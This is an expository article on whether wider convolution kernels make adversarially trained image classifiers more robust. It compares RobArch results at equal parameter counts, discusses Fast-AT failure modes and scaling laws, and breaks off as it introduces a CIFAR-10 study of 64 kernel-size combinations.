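# Kernel Size in Adversarially Trained Convolutional Networks

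## Convolution kernels and adversarial training

A convolutional neural network classifies images by sliding small grids of learned numbers over them. Each grid is called a kernel, and its size k is the length of its side, so a 3×3 kernel has k = 3 and covers nine neighbouring positions. Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has altered slightly to make the network err, so that it errs less often on such images later. It is not known whether wider kernels make an adversarially trained network harder to fool, or whether any gain would come from each kernel covering more of the image or from the extra parameters and computation that wider kernels usually add.

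The preferred kernel size for ordinary image classifiers has changed over time. Small kernels became the norm after *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reported strong results from deep stacks of 3×3 layers. Replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in one network with a single 5×5 layer raised the error rate by 7%. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network called ConvNeXt. During its development, a change from 3×3 to 7×7 kernels raised accuracy on ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) from 79.9% to 80.6% with about the same computation. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested larger kernels in a network called RepLKNet, which reached 82.11% with 3×3 kernels, 83.02% with 13×13 and 83.07% with kernels of up to 31×31. The gains in both 2022 papers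 are modest, but they favor larger kernels, unlike the 2014 result.

Research on adversarial robustness mostly used 3×3 kernels. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that the field had focused on better training methods while holding the architecture fixed, typically at some variant of the wide residual network, which uses 3×3 kernels. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, again with 3×3 as the default. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *RobArch* that the few studies that did vary the architecture rarely held network size constant. This is a serious gap because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. If a network with 7×7 kernels beats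 one with 3×3 kernels but also has more parameters, the improvement could come from either difference.

### What a convolution computes

Take a 3×3 image whose right-hand column is bright, and a 2×2 kernel that subtracts left from right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&6\\1&1&6\\1&1&6\end{pmatrix} * \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

At the top-left position, the kernel covers four 1s. Multiplying each by the weight above it and adding the results gives −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. One step to the right, the sum is −1 + 6 − 1 + 6 = 10. The output is large exactly where the brightness jumps, so this kernel detects vertical edges. In a real network, training sets the weights, and the resulting kernels are seldom this tidy. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, highlight two properties of convolution: only a few inputs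 contribute to each output, and the same weights apply at every location.

The output in the example is smaller than the input because the kernel fits in only two positions along each side. The loss adds up over many layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case of ten 5×5 layers, which shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, discarding about 30% of it. Networks therefore surround the input with a border of zeros, called padding. For odd k, a border (k − 1)/2 zeros wide keeps the size unchanged, so a 3×3 kernel needs one row of zeros on each side and a 7×7 kernel needs three.

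The stride s is the distance the kernel moves between one position and the next. With input side i and padding p, the output side is

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 thus turns a 5×5 input, padded by one, into a 3×3 output. Dilation leaves gaps between the kernel's weights. At dilation d the kernel spans k + (k − 1)(d − 1) positions along each axis, so a 3×3 kernel with d = 3 spans a 7×7 area with nine weights. Dilation widens the area a kernel spans without adding parameters, but the kernel skips most of the positions in that area.

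Images have three colour channels, and layers inside a network often have hundreds. A standard, or dense, convolution has a separate k×k kernel for each pair of input and output channels, so a layer with M input and N output channels has k²MN weights. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately and needs only k²M weights. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) explains that because a depthwise convolution cannot combine channels, designers follow it with a 1×1 convolution that does. Its example is a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels. At k = 3, the dense version has 2.36 million weights, while the depthwise version with its 1×1 layer has 0.27 million, fewer than 5,000 of them in the depthwise kernels.

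Widening that layer to k = 7 would take the dense version to 12.8 million weights and the depthwise kernels to about 25,000. Because widening dense kernels makes the network much bigger and widening depthwise kernels hardly does, a result for one type does not automatically hold for the other.

Some kernels are in the stem, the first layers of a network, which turn the image into a smaller feature map (the grid of values passed to the next layer). In ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 26 million parameters, the stem is a 7×7 convolution with stride 2 followed by pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Together they shrink each side of the image fourfold. A patchify stem makes the same reduction with one 4×4 convolution with stride 4, which divides the image into non-overlapping patches. The networks that Huang and colleagues train on small images start with one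 3×3 convolution with stride 1.

Several stages of residual blocks follow the stem. A residual block is a short run of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The basic block has two 3×3 convolutions. The bottleneck block, which ResNet-50 uses, has a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 layer, and a 1×1 layer that restores them. Raising k in ResNet-50 therefore usually means replacing each block's 3×3 layer and leaving the stem unchanged.

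Findings from ordinary training may not carry over to adversarial training. One example is the inverted bottleneck, which is wider in the middle than at its ends. Liu and colleagues adopted it for ConvNeXt after it slightly improved accuracy and reduced computation. Peng and colleagues, who trained adversarially and held the parameter count fixed, found that it harms robustness.

### The receptive field

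One 3×3 layer sees little, but the next layer reads outputs that each already cover a 3×3 area, and so the view grows with depth. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its side r for a network of L layers in sequence:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

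Each layer widens the receptive field by k − 1 positions, where k is the kernel width, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers, because one step on a downsampled feature map corresponds to several pixels of the image. The calculation is the same for depthwise and dense kernels. For a dilated kernel, k is the full span, including the gaps.

Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 give r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, and a single 7×7 layer gives r = 1 + 6 = 7. Swapping one for the other therefore keeps r the same but changes the number of weights and nonlinearities. With C channels throughout, Simonyan and Zisserman count 27C² weights in the three dense 3×3 layers and 49C², or 81% more, in the dense 7×7 layer. The stack also applies a nonlinearity (in their networks, a function that sets negative values to zero) after each of its three layers, while the 7×7 layer has only one. Simonyan and Zisserman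 regard the stack as a 7×7 layer whose filters are constrained to be built from 3×3 filters.

Stride makes the receptive field grow quickly. If the first of the three small layers has stride 2, r rises from 7 to 11. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues compute a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of its usual 224-pixel input images. In theory, 3×3 kernels in every block are therefore enough for the last layer to cover the whole image, so if wider kernels help, r alone cannot explain why.

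The effective receptive field reflects the pixels a unit uses more closely than the theoretical receptive field does. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) define it as the pixels with a non-negligible influence on the unit, measured by the gradient of the unit's output with respect to each pixel. They show that it is roughly bell-shaped and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

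### Adversarial training and its attacks

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. A threat model specifies which changes the attacker can make. The usual one, ℓ∞, lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by at most ε. Since images store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight levels in either direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives 8/255 as a common benchmark value for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. On ImageNet the usual value is 4/255, though papers also report results at 2/255 and 8/255. Robustness figures measured at different values of ε are not comparable.

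Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and L for the loss, which is high when the network gets the label wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

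No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each value moves by the step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. If ε is 8 levels and α is 2, as in the CIFAR-10 training of Huang and colleagues, a pixel value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If earlier steps have brought it to 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A neighbouring value that began at 60 and is now 57, with a negative gradient, moves to 55, and the projection leaves it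 there because it is within range. After ten such steps, the trainer updates the weights on the altered image instead of the original.

To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is evidence about the networks they tested, not a proof, and researchers have since added further attacks to their evaluations.

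Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the resulting network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and ε. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. One large wide residual network in the study by Huang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 85.51% on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.78% under 20 steps of PGD and 54.52% under 40 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack may fool the network on more images. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four complementary attacks, has become the standard test because it is harder to pass than a short PGD run.

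### Fast training and how it fails

PGD with N steps makes training roughly N times slower, so comparing many architectures takes very long. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced the attack to one step. Their method, which later papers call Fast-AT, starts from a random change within the budget, takes a single large gradient step and clips the result. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, all with the same techniques for speeding up training. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

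| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe the single-step method as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own results it is 4.6 points behind when both use the same speed-ups. Peng and colleagues note that a ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT does worse under AutoAttack than one trained with standard adversarial training. They use Fast-AT to screen design choices on ImageNet and standard adversarial training for their final networks.

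The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training, but an attack with several smaller steps fools it on every image. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, and in the table it is highest in the worst run. The random start helps, but *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 it only delays catastrophic overfitting from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

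Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more diverse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this and argues that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, and a single gradient step, which treats the loss as linear, is more accurate over a short distance. If so, the protection should disappear as ε grows, and the same paper finds that it does. Later remedies work better, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), they still do not adequately explain the mechanism.

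This collapse complicates comparisons between architectures because a network's design can influence whether it occurs. Peng and colleagues encountered it when they made their networks deeper and narrower at a fixed parameter count. Robustness improved up to a point and then fell sharply. A very low robust accuracy after Fast-AT may therefore reflect a failed training run, and the same design might do well under multi-step PGD.

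## Parameter count and compute: whether the gain survives an equal budget

Wider dense kernels also add capacity, so only a comparison of networks with the same budget can show whether kernel size itself helps. The budget can be the number of parameters, the computation needed to classify one image, or the computation needed to train the network. The best evidence comes from comparisons at equal parameter count, and it goes against large dense kernels.

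### What a wider kernel costs

The usual unit of computation is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add at every position of the output, so the cost of a layer is its number of weights times the height H and width W of its output. With C_in input and C_out output channels, or C channels in a depthwise layer, that is

$$\text{dense: } k^2\, C_{in}\, C_{out}\, H W \qquad\qquad \text{depthwise: } k^2\, C\, H W$$

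multiply-adds. Going from k = 3 to k = 5 multiplies the cost of a layer by 25/9, or 2.8, and going to k = 7 multiplies it by 49/9, or 5.4. How much the whole network grows depends on how much of it consists of such layers.

ResNet-50 has sixteen 3×3 layers in its residual blocks, divided into four stages. From each stage to the next, the number of channels doubles and the height and width of the feature map halve.

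| Stage | 3×3 layers | Channels | Map side | Weights, k = 3 | Weights, k = 7 | Multiply-adds, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 56 | 0.11M | 0.60M | 0.35 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 28 | 0.59M | 3.21M | 0.46 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 256 | 14 | 3.54M | 19.27M | 0.69 billion |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 7 | 7.08M | 38.54M | 0.35 billion |
| Total | 16 | | | 11.3M | 61.6M | 1.85 billion |

The rest of the network stays the same, so the total rises from 25.56 million parameters at k = 3 to 45.68 million at k = 5 and 75.86 million at k = 7. For a 224-pixel image, the multiply-adds rise from 4.1 billion to 7.4 billion and then 12.3 billion. Both measures roughly triple between k = 3 and k = 7, so for this network, matching parameter counts also roughly matches compute.

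The three layers of the last stage receive 63% of the added weights. All sixteen layers still need the same amount of computation, because a layer with four times the weights is applied at a quarter of the positions.

Enlarging depthwise kernels adds far fewer parameters. ConvNeXt-T, a small version of ConvNeXt with about 29 million parameters, has 18 depthwise layers with a total of 6,624 channels. Going from 3×3 to 7×7 kernels adds 40 weights per channel, or about 0.26 million altogether, which is less than 1% of the network. The same change adds 50.3 million weights to ResNet-50.

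Using 7×7 kernels in ResNet-50 while keeping it at 25.56 million parameters would require cutting every layer to about 57% of its usual channels. That would be the most direct test of kernel size at an equal parameter count, but Peng and colleagues do not report it. They let the plain ResNet-50's parameter count increase with kernel size and made their equal-parameter comparisons later, on a network they had already improved in other ways.

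### The gain when the network may grow

For *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50 and changing one component at a time. They mostly adjusted the channels to keep each network near 26 million parameters, but not when they changed kernel size. They trained all the networks in this search with Fast-AT at a perturbation budget of 5/255. They had also tried 2.5/255, which gave better clean accuracy but less resistance to strong attacks, and 7.5/255, which had the opposite effect. They then attacked each network with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 validation images, at ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

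At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.43% with 3×3 kernels in the blocks, 32.77% with 5×5 and 34.67% with 7×7. The paper bases the ninth of its 18 design guidelines on these results. The guideline recommends larger kernels as an option for scaling up a network because they improve robustness significantly, though they also raise capacity.

The 4.2-point gain is real, but the wider kernels that produced it add many parameters. Peng and colleagues got 34.07% from the original 3×3 network by replacing its activation function, the nonlinearity after each layer, with a smoother one called SiLU, which adds no parameters. Rearranging the blocks among the four stages, from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1, gave 33.33% with 25.71 million parameters, better than the 5×5 network's result with 45.68 million. These results don't explain why the wider kernels helped, but they show that a gain of this size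 requires neither a wider kernel nor a larger network.

### Why capacity alone could produce it

There is good reason to expect a network with 50 million extra parameters to be more robust, wherever the parameters are. Mądry and colleagues attribute the need for capacity to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another in the space of possible images. Ordinary training only requires the boundary to pass between the training images, while adversarial training also requires it to avoid every permitted altered version of each image. Under ℓ∞, those versions fill a small cube around the original, and a boundary that bends around many cubes is more complicated than one that passes between points.

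Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran an early controlled experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2, keeping the rest of the design fixed. They trained each version once with adversarial examples and once without. Because clean accuracy also rose with size, they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose consistently with size under single-step attacks, but a medium-sized network had the highest ratio when trained without adversarial examples.

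The evidence is weaker for stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found the same trend, with some exceptions, under multi-step attacks, but their training gave little protection against them. One such attack at ε = 8/255 reduced the adversarially trained Inception v3 to 3.0% accuracy.

At ε = 4/255, ResNet-50 retains 54.3% of its clean accuracy under attack with 3×3 kernels, 57.8% with 5×5 kernels and 58.1% with 7×7 kernels. Going from 5×5 to 7×7 therefore hardly changes this share. It mostly improves classification in general, with clean accuracy rising from 56.73% to 59.70%.

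*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 using six adversarial training methods with ten random seeds each, which gave 60 networks per architecture. It then counted the training images that all 60 networks got wrong, evaluating each network at its peak robust accuracy during training. The count fell with capacity, from 8,979 of 50,000 images for MobileNet-V2, the smallest architecture, to 5,217 for ResNet-18, and to 1,697 and 1,559 for the wide residual networks WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10.

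Larger networks can learn most of these images, so Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted. They argue that classifying some images robustly depends on features that a small network cannot represent. If so, extra capacity helps by letting a network learn more of the images, and there is no obvious reason it would have to come from wider kernels. But the four architectures differ in more than size. The two wide residual networks differ only in depth, which makes them the cleanest comparison, and the count falls by just 8% between them.

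The usefulness of a parameter also depends on where it is in the network. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on growing compact robust networks during training, stresses that capacity is not one-dimensional and cites experiments in which shrinking a network's last stage improved its robustness. The best block arrangement in *RobArch* also has only one block in the last stage. Since that stage receives most of the weights that wider kernels add to ResNet-50, much of the new capacity may be in the wrong place. A fair comparison therefore needs other networks of about the same size, preferably ones that distribute their parameters differently.

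### How large a difference has to be

Many of the differences in such comparisons are around one point, so it matters how precise the figures are. If a network classifies a share p of n attacked test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At a robust accuracy of 35%, the standard error is 1.5 points for 1,000 images and 0.21 points for 50,000, which gives 95% intervals of about ±3.0 and ±0.4 points. For the difference between two networks, the intervals grow to about ±4.2 and ±0.6 points if their errors are treated as independent. A test on 1,000 images would therefore barely separate the 3×3 ResNet-50 from the 7×7 one, although they are 4.2 points apart. In practice, the precision is somewhat better when both networks are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

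This formula covers only the variation from the choice of test images. Training the same network again with a different random seed also changes the result. *RobArch* gives one run per design, but a follow-up paper from the same group, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), measures this variation. They trained ResNet-50 and four successively improved versions of it three times each, again with Fast-AT on ImageNet, and evaluated each run three times. The standard deviation of robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was between 0.10 and 0.31 points, depending on the version.

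When the two sources of error are combined, a difference between two single runs has to exceed roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gains from wider kernels in the plain ResNet-50 are well above this range, but several of the differences between models of equal size are not.

### Standard networks of similar size

The appendix of *RobArch* contains results for many well-known networks, all with the same Fast-AT training. Three of them compare naturally with a ResNet-50 that has larger kernels. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have more of the same 3×3 blocks as the standard ResNet-50, while WideResNet50-2 has the same number of blocks but twice the channels in its 3×3 layers. The accuracies and parameter counts below are from Peng and colleagues, and the multiply-adds are calculated from the layer sizes.

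| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, k = 3 | 26M | 4.1 billion | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| ResNet-50, k = 5 | 46M | 7.4 billion | 56.73% | 44.55% | 32.77% | 14.62% |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 7.8 billion | 58.04% | 45.72% | 33.90% | 15.93% |
| ResNet-152 | 60M | 11.5 billion | 61.55% | 48.50% | 35.85% | 15.87% |
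| WideResNet50-2 | 69M | 11.4 billion | 60.66% | 46.99% | 34.10% | 15.37% |
| ResNet-50, k = 7 | 76M | 12.3 billion | 59.70% | 47.28% | 34.67% | 14.99% |

Extra depth beats wider kernels at both sizes. ResNet-101 has about as many parameters as the 5×5 network and is 1.1 points ahead at ε = 4/255. ResNet-152 has 16 million fewer parameters than the 7×7 network, uses slightly less computation, and is 1.2 points ahead. Each gap is close to the smallest that single runs can establish, but the deeper network also leads on clean images and at both other values of ε.

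Widening the network and enlarging its kernels help about equally. The 7×7 network has 10% more parameters than WideResNet50-2, and is 0.6 points better at ε = 4/255 and 0.4 points worse at 8/255. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The 5×5 ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have similar theoretical receptive fields, because adding layers also widens the receptive field. The formula of Araujo and colleagues gives about 950 pixels for the 5×5 ResNet-50 and about 1,030 for ResNet-101. The two networks are also similar in parameters and computation, and ResNet-101, which has more layers and smaller kernels, does slightly better.

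The standard networks were part of a broad survey, and none of these results came from a planned experiment on kernel size. Most of the networks' other design choices date from work on ordinary accuracy. Some networks in the same survey do much better for their size. RegNetY-8GF, from a family developed in an automated design study, reaches 40.15% with 39 million parameters, so size evidently explains only part of a network's robustness.

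### The equal-parameter tests

Peng and colleagues ran a more deliberate comparison, starting from RobArch-S, a network that combines their best changes to ResNet-50. RobArch-S has 26 million parameters, still uses 3×3 kernels in its blocks, and reaches a robust accuracy of 39.88% at ε = 4/255. They enlarged it first to about 46 million parameters and then to about 104 million, to match the sizes of a competing family of transformers. At each size they tried wider kernels, more channels and more blocks. The best network at 46 million became RobArch-M, which was the starting point for the networks at 104 million.

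| Network | Parameters | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | 26.14M | 62.27% | 51.67% | 39.88% | 18.99% |
| RobArch-S with k = 5 | 45.95M | 63.82% | 52.89% | 41.00% | 19.90% |
| RobArch-S with more channels | 46.16M | 63.52% | 53.11% | 41.43% | 20.27% |
| RobArch-S with more blocks (RobArch-M) | 45.90M | 64.40% | 53.97% | 42.06% | 20.98% |
| RobArch-M with k = 7 | 103.89M | 64.08% | 52.92% | 40.70% | 19.61% |
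| RobArch-M with more channels (RobArch-L) | 104.07M | 66.08% | 55.52% | 43.81% | 22.50% |
| Deeper, narrower variant of RobArch-L | 104.13M | 64.91% | 54.64% | 43.09% | 21.81% |

At 46 million parameters, the 5×5 network is the least robust of the three at every attack strength. At ε = 4/255, it trails the deeper network by 1.1 points and the wider one by 0.4, though the 0.4-point gap is too small to mean much. It still improves on RobArch-S by 1.1 points. In the plain ResNet-50, the same kernel change added 2.3 points with about the same number of extra parameters.

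The result is much clearer at 104 million parameters, where the 7×7 network reaches 40.70%, 3.1 points below the network with more channels. It is also 1.4 points below RobArch-M, the 3×3 network it came from, despite having more than twice the parameters, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the decline. Either the wide kernels did harm here, or they did not suit the rest of the design or its training.

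The 7×7 network's results after Fast-AT do not resemble catastrophic overfitting, though a milder training problem remains possible. Its clean accuracy fell slightly, and its robust accuracy fell by one to one and a half points at all three values of ε. In one of the deep, narrow networks where Peng and colleagues encountered catastrophic overfitting, clean accuracy jumped to 61.36% while robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell to 5.67%.

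The location of the new weights doesn't explain the result well either. Unlike ResNet-50, RobArch-M has only one block in its last stage, and only about 16% of the weights that 7×7 kernels add are there. Peng and colleagues suspect instead that a larger receptive field helps the attacker. They cite a separate test in which dilation reduced robust accuracy without changing the parameter count.

The 46-million-parameter networks tested by Peng and colleagues differ in more ways than their labels indicate. The layer widths listed in *Robust Principles* imply that changing only the kernels of RobArch-S to 5×5 would give about 38 million parameters. To reach 45.95 million, the network must have had other additions, most likely about 10% more channels. The deeper network also has 17 to 21% more channels than RobArch-S. The tests at this size therefore compare wider kernels with slightly more channels,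 more blocks with somewhat more channels, and about a third more channels alone. If anything, the extra channels make the 5×5 kernels look better than they would on their own. The 7×7 test comes close to isolating kernel size, since changing only the kernels of RobArch-M gives about 101 million of the 103.89 million parameters.

### How far the result reaches

The guidelines in *RobArch* are more favourable to large kernels than these numbers are. According to Guideline 17, kernel size, depth and width all contribute to robustness when a network is scaled up, and depth is the most effective. This fits the networks at 46 million parameters, but not the 7×7 network at 104 million, which lost robustness. Elsewhere in the paper, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that kernel size is not an effective choice when all the other changes compete for the same budget. The recommendations in their follow-up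 cover ranges of depth and width, a convolutional stem, a module that reweights channels, and smooth activation functions, but not body kernel size.

The equal-parameter tests may have favoured 3×3 kernels. Before running them, Peng and colleagues had already used 3×3 kernels to choose the number of blocks per stage, the channel widths, the activation function and the placement of normalisation, and those choices may not suit larger kernels. A network with 7×7 kernels might do best with fewer blocks, for instance, since it needs fewer layers to cover the same area. Separate improvements can also combine badly. In the paper, three changes to the channel layout scored 31.26%, 32.09% and 32.04% on their own but only 31.04% together. A fairer test would search for the best depth and width at each kernel size and compare the resulting networks.

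The training and evaluation also limit the conclusion. Peng and colleagues found that Fast-AT and standard adversarial training gave the same ranking of three networks, with similar gaps, but all three had 3×3 kernels. They tested their final networks with AutoAttack, but these did not include any of the variants with larger kernels in the blocks. They ran each variant once and did not test 7×7 kernels at 46 million parameters or 5×5 kernels at 104 million, which leaves only two data points. The 3.1-point deficit at 104 million parameters is too big to be due to chance alone, but it comes from a single design.

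### Matching computation or training time instead

Peng and colleagues matched parameters but not computation. The layer widths suggest that the larger kernels did not lose because they received less computation. RobArch-M with 7×7 kernels needs roughly 28 billion multiply-adds per image, against 25 to 26 billion for RobArch-L. The three networks with 46 million parameters differ in multiply-adds by less than a tenth, and the 5×5 network probably uses the most. Matching multiply-adds exactly would have made the 7×7 network slightly smaller, which is unlikely to have closed a gap of 3.1 points.

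Training time depends on how many images a network trains on as well as on its size. Peng and colleagues ran Fast-AT for 15 epochs regardless of network size, so larger networks got more computation. ResNet-50 needs three times as many multiply-adds per pass with 7×7 kernels as with 3×3 kernels. With the same total computation, the 3×3 version could train for about three times as long or use a better attack. When Peng and colleagues replaced Fast-AT with standard adversarial training, the 3×3 ResNet-50's accuracy under the same PGD test rose from 30.43% to 39.66%. That change takes more training time but adds no parameters, and the gain is more than twice the gain from 7×7 kernels.

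The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted formulas for the resulting loss. For a given quality of images, one of the formulas has the form

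$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to too small a network and the second the loss due to too little data. E is what remains however large both become. Training computation is proportional to N × D in their networks, so at a fixed budget tripling N leaves only a third of the images. A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second, and beyond some size the total gets worse.

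Bartoldson and colleagues found that the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time was past that point. It had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69% at ε = 8/255. With the same training computation, they reached 71.59% with a 79-million-parameter network by training it on more data. The difference of 0.9 points on 10,000 test images is not decisive on its own, but robust accuracy also declined with size across the other networks they trained at this budget. They estimate that the best number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the available computation. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

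The same reversal occurs outside vision. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models need fewer examples than smaller ones during adversarial training but more computation, so which size looks better depends on whether examples or computation are limited.

Of the three budgets, training time is thus the least favourable to dense kernels, at least when more data or longer training would still help. It also matters more than in ordinary training, because multi-step attacks require so much computation. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues cannot by itself settle whether the gain from larger kernels holds at an equal budget. They fitted it to networks that differ in depth and width, and it counts all parameters equally, whereas the *RobArch* results suggest that a parameter in a wider kernel improves robustness less than one in an additional block.

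Widening the depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt-T from 3×3 to 7×7 adds under 1% to the parameters and about 2% to the multiply-adds. In networks with depthwise kernels, comparing kernel sizes without otherwise resizing the network is therefore close to an equal-budget test, except on hardware that runs wide depthwise kernels slowly.

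## Kernel size relative to image size

A 7×7 kernel covers one sixty-fourth of the 56×56 feature map in the first stage of ResNet-50, and all of the 7×7 map in the last. Peng and colleagues tested wide kernels on ImageNet photographs, but much of the research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so the same kernel covers a much larger share of each image. If a kernel's effect depends on how much of the map it covers, results from small images may not hold for large ones, or vice versa.

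### How much of a kernel lands on the image

The last stage of many CIFAR-10 networks has 8×8 feature maps, so a 9×9 kernel is wider than the map. Even at the four central positions, only 64 of the kernel's 81 weights cover real values. At a corner, 25 do, and the other 56 cover padding. A weight over padding is multiplied by zero, so it adds nothing to the output at that position and receives no gradient from it.

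For a kernel of odd size k on a map n positions wide, with zero padding and stride 1, the average share of weights that land on real values is

$$\left(1 - \frac{k^2 - 1}{4kn}\right)^2 .$$

With k = 9 and n = 8, this gives (1 − 80/288)² = 52%. A 3×3 kernel on the same map gives 84%.

| Side of feature map | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (last stage, ImageNet) | 82% | 69% | 57% | 47% |
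| 8 (last stage, CIFAR-10) | 84% | 72% | 62% | 52% |
| 16 | 92% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| 32 (first stage, CIFAR-10) | 96% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| 56 (first stage, ImageNet) | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

The 9×9 kernel covers about 42 values of the 8×8 map on average, against 30 for a 7×7 kernel, so it uses 32 more weights to cover 12 more values. Going from 3×3 to 5×5 adds 16 weights and covers 10.5 more values.

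An ImageNet network has larger feature maps than a CIFAR-10 network in its earlier stages but not in its last, so if padding limits wide kernels, they should do best in those earlier stages. Padding may also affect attacks, since Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) report in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* that attacks often produce unusual perturbations at the image borders.

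### Sixty-four combinations of kernel sizes

The broadest test on small images is in the appendix of the study by Huang and colleagues. Their network has three stages, and they let each stage use dense 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels independently, which gives 4³ = 64 networks. They evaluated all 64 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (64×64 images in 200 classes).

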